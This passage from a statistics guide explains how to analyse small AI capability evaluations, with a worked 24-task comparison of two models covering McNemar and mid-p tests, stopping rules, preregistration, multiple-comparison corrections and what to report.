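With the usual cut-off of 3.84, the false positive rate is up to 10%, twice the nominal 5%. A cut-off of 4.5 keeps the rate close to 5%, though slightly above it in the last row, where the difficulty is concentrated in a few tasks. A simulation that gave every task the same difficulty would not have shown this.

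The observed T of 5.55 is above 4.5. If the tasks are a random sample from a large pool, an unconditional test that ranks results by T gives a p-value of 0.045. The version that Fagerland and colleagues studied ranks results by McNemar's statistic and gives 0.064, because it also allows for the possibility that the models disagree on every task. The mid-p value is 0.0625. All three are defensible, and an evaluator who picked one after seeing the data could make the result significant or not significant at the 5% level.

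### A capability without a proven difference

The newer model's four successes are strong evidence that it has the capability, if the grader's errors are independent. The evidence that it is better than the older model is weak. Both can be true because the two tests compare the newer model with different things.

The capability test compares the newer model's score, 4 out of 24, with a known floor of 2%. The other test compares that score with the older model's success rate, which the evaluator has to estimate from 24 failures in 24 tasks. The older model's true rate could be as high as 11.7%, and the newer model's could be as low as 5.9% (one-sided 95% limits). Suppose both have a true rate of 8%. A model with that rate fails all 24 tasks 14% of the time and solves four or more 12% of the time, so neither score would be surprising by itself.

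The newer model is not necessarily better just because it is significantly above the floor and the older one is not. The older model may have the same ability and have scored lower by chance. The 95% Bonett–Price interval for the newer model's advantage runs from −2.1 to 32.9 percentage points, which includes both no difference and a very large one.

For safety, the capability finding matters more than the difference between the models. A developer who has promised safeguards for any model with this capability should apply them to the newer model, whether or not it differs from the older one. Because the difference is unproven, the older model should be checked again too. If the older model is already in use, an evaluator who relied on the p-value of 0.019 might wrongly conclude that only the newer model carries the risk.

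More tasks would help settle the comparison. By Kotawala's formula, the benchmark would need about 39 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of four tasks in 24. The actual number of tasks divided by the required number, which Kotawala calls the "resolution ratio", is 0.61. This ratio doesn't show whether the observed gap is real.

An evaluator who reran only the four tasks that the newer model solved would be choosing them because that model succeeded, perhaps by luck. A fair follow-up would rerun both models on those tasks and exclude the original results from the new test. Its conclusion would apply only to those tasks.

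### What to decide before seeing the data

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect measured safety, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation and reports that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent result. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol in which evaluators file their goals, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped repository before collecting data, then explain any departures from the plan.

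For a small evaluation, the plan should settle:

- whether the claim is about these particular tasks or about similar tasks in general
- the null hypotheses, the floor rate and the evidence for it
- the exact test, including whether it is one-sided and how it ranks results
- the number of tasks and runs, and the rule for stopping
- how to score crashes, refusals and partial solutions
- which comparisons count as planned, and how to correct for their number

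The stopping rule deserves particular care. Suppose the evaluator sees the 4–0 split and adds tasks until one more is discordant. If the models are equally good, there is a 50% chance that this task favours the newer one, which would lower the mid-p value to 0.031 and turn an inconclusive result into a false alarm. Kotawala found that a test needs roughly double the usual threshold to stay valid however often the evaluator looks at the data.

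The sample size should depend on the smallest effect that would matter. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns studies of how much AI helps people cause harm, recommends a 95% chance of detecting that effect, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. If a 10% success rate would be worrying and the floor is 2%, a test at the 5% level on 24 tasks requires three successes to flag a model, and it detects a model with a 10% success rate only 44% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take 89 tasks and a threshold of five successes.

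Corrections for multiple comparisons involve the same trade-off. Four models make six pairs, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found about a 19% chance of at least one false positive when simulated models were equally good. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that strict corrections can hide real risks, and recommends reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values. A reasonable compromise is to rank models using corrected p-values and use uncorrected ones to decide what to test further.

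### What to report

Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. For a paired comparison, the most useful addition is all four counts. In the example, 0 tasks were solved by both models, 4 by only the newer model, 0 by only the older model, and 20 by neither. Readers can calculate any of the p-values above from these counts, but not from two percentages.

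A complete summary of the 24-task evaluation could read:

> The newer model solved 4 of 24 tasks, more than the 2% floor for grader error explains (exact p = 0.0012; one-sided 95% lower limit 5.9%). The older model solved none (one-sided 95% upper limit 11.7%). The difference was 16.7 percentage points in the newer model's favor (95% interval −2.1 to 32.9; planned McNemar mid-p test, p = 0.0625). The data do not establish that the models differ or that they are equivalent.

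The report should also state how the evaluator checked the grader, which tasks are related, and the largest false-alarm rate found in the simulation. It can include comparisons the evaluator thought of later, labeled as such. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) corrected for multiple tests within each family, including one of 40 paired comparisons, and marked analyses added after seeing earlier results as exploratory.

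Separate confidence intervals for each model are useful but cannot replace a paired test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), suggests that scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 may not be distinguishable because their intervals overlap. The intervals for 83 and 89 also overlap, but suppose both models answered the same questions and the better one got everything right that the other did. The models then differ on six questions, all of which only the better model got right, and a paired test gives a mid-p value of 0.016.

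### When the chi-square table is good enough

If the structural checks find no problem, the chi-square table is adequate in these cases:

- Two models have separate runs, with at least ten expected successes and ten expected failures each.
- Two models share the same items, and the evaluator expects at least 25 to be discordant. The size of a nominal 5% test is then between 5% and 6%.
- The analysis is a regression with few coefficients, and its simulated size stays between about 4% and 6% over the plausible range.

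Simple pass/fail comparisons rarely need the table, because software can calculate a mid-p or exact value just as quickly. The table is more useful for regressions with several predictors, which have no convenient exact test.

An approximation that is good at the 5% level may be poor for much smaller p-values. If a decision requires p below 0.001, the evaluator has to simulate the test's size at that level. This takes about a million datasets for the same relative precision as 20,000 at 5%. A p-value close to the threshold needs a second calculation at any level, even with hundreds of discordant items, as in Kotawala's HellaSwag comparison.
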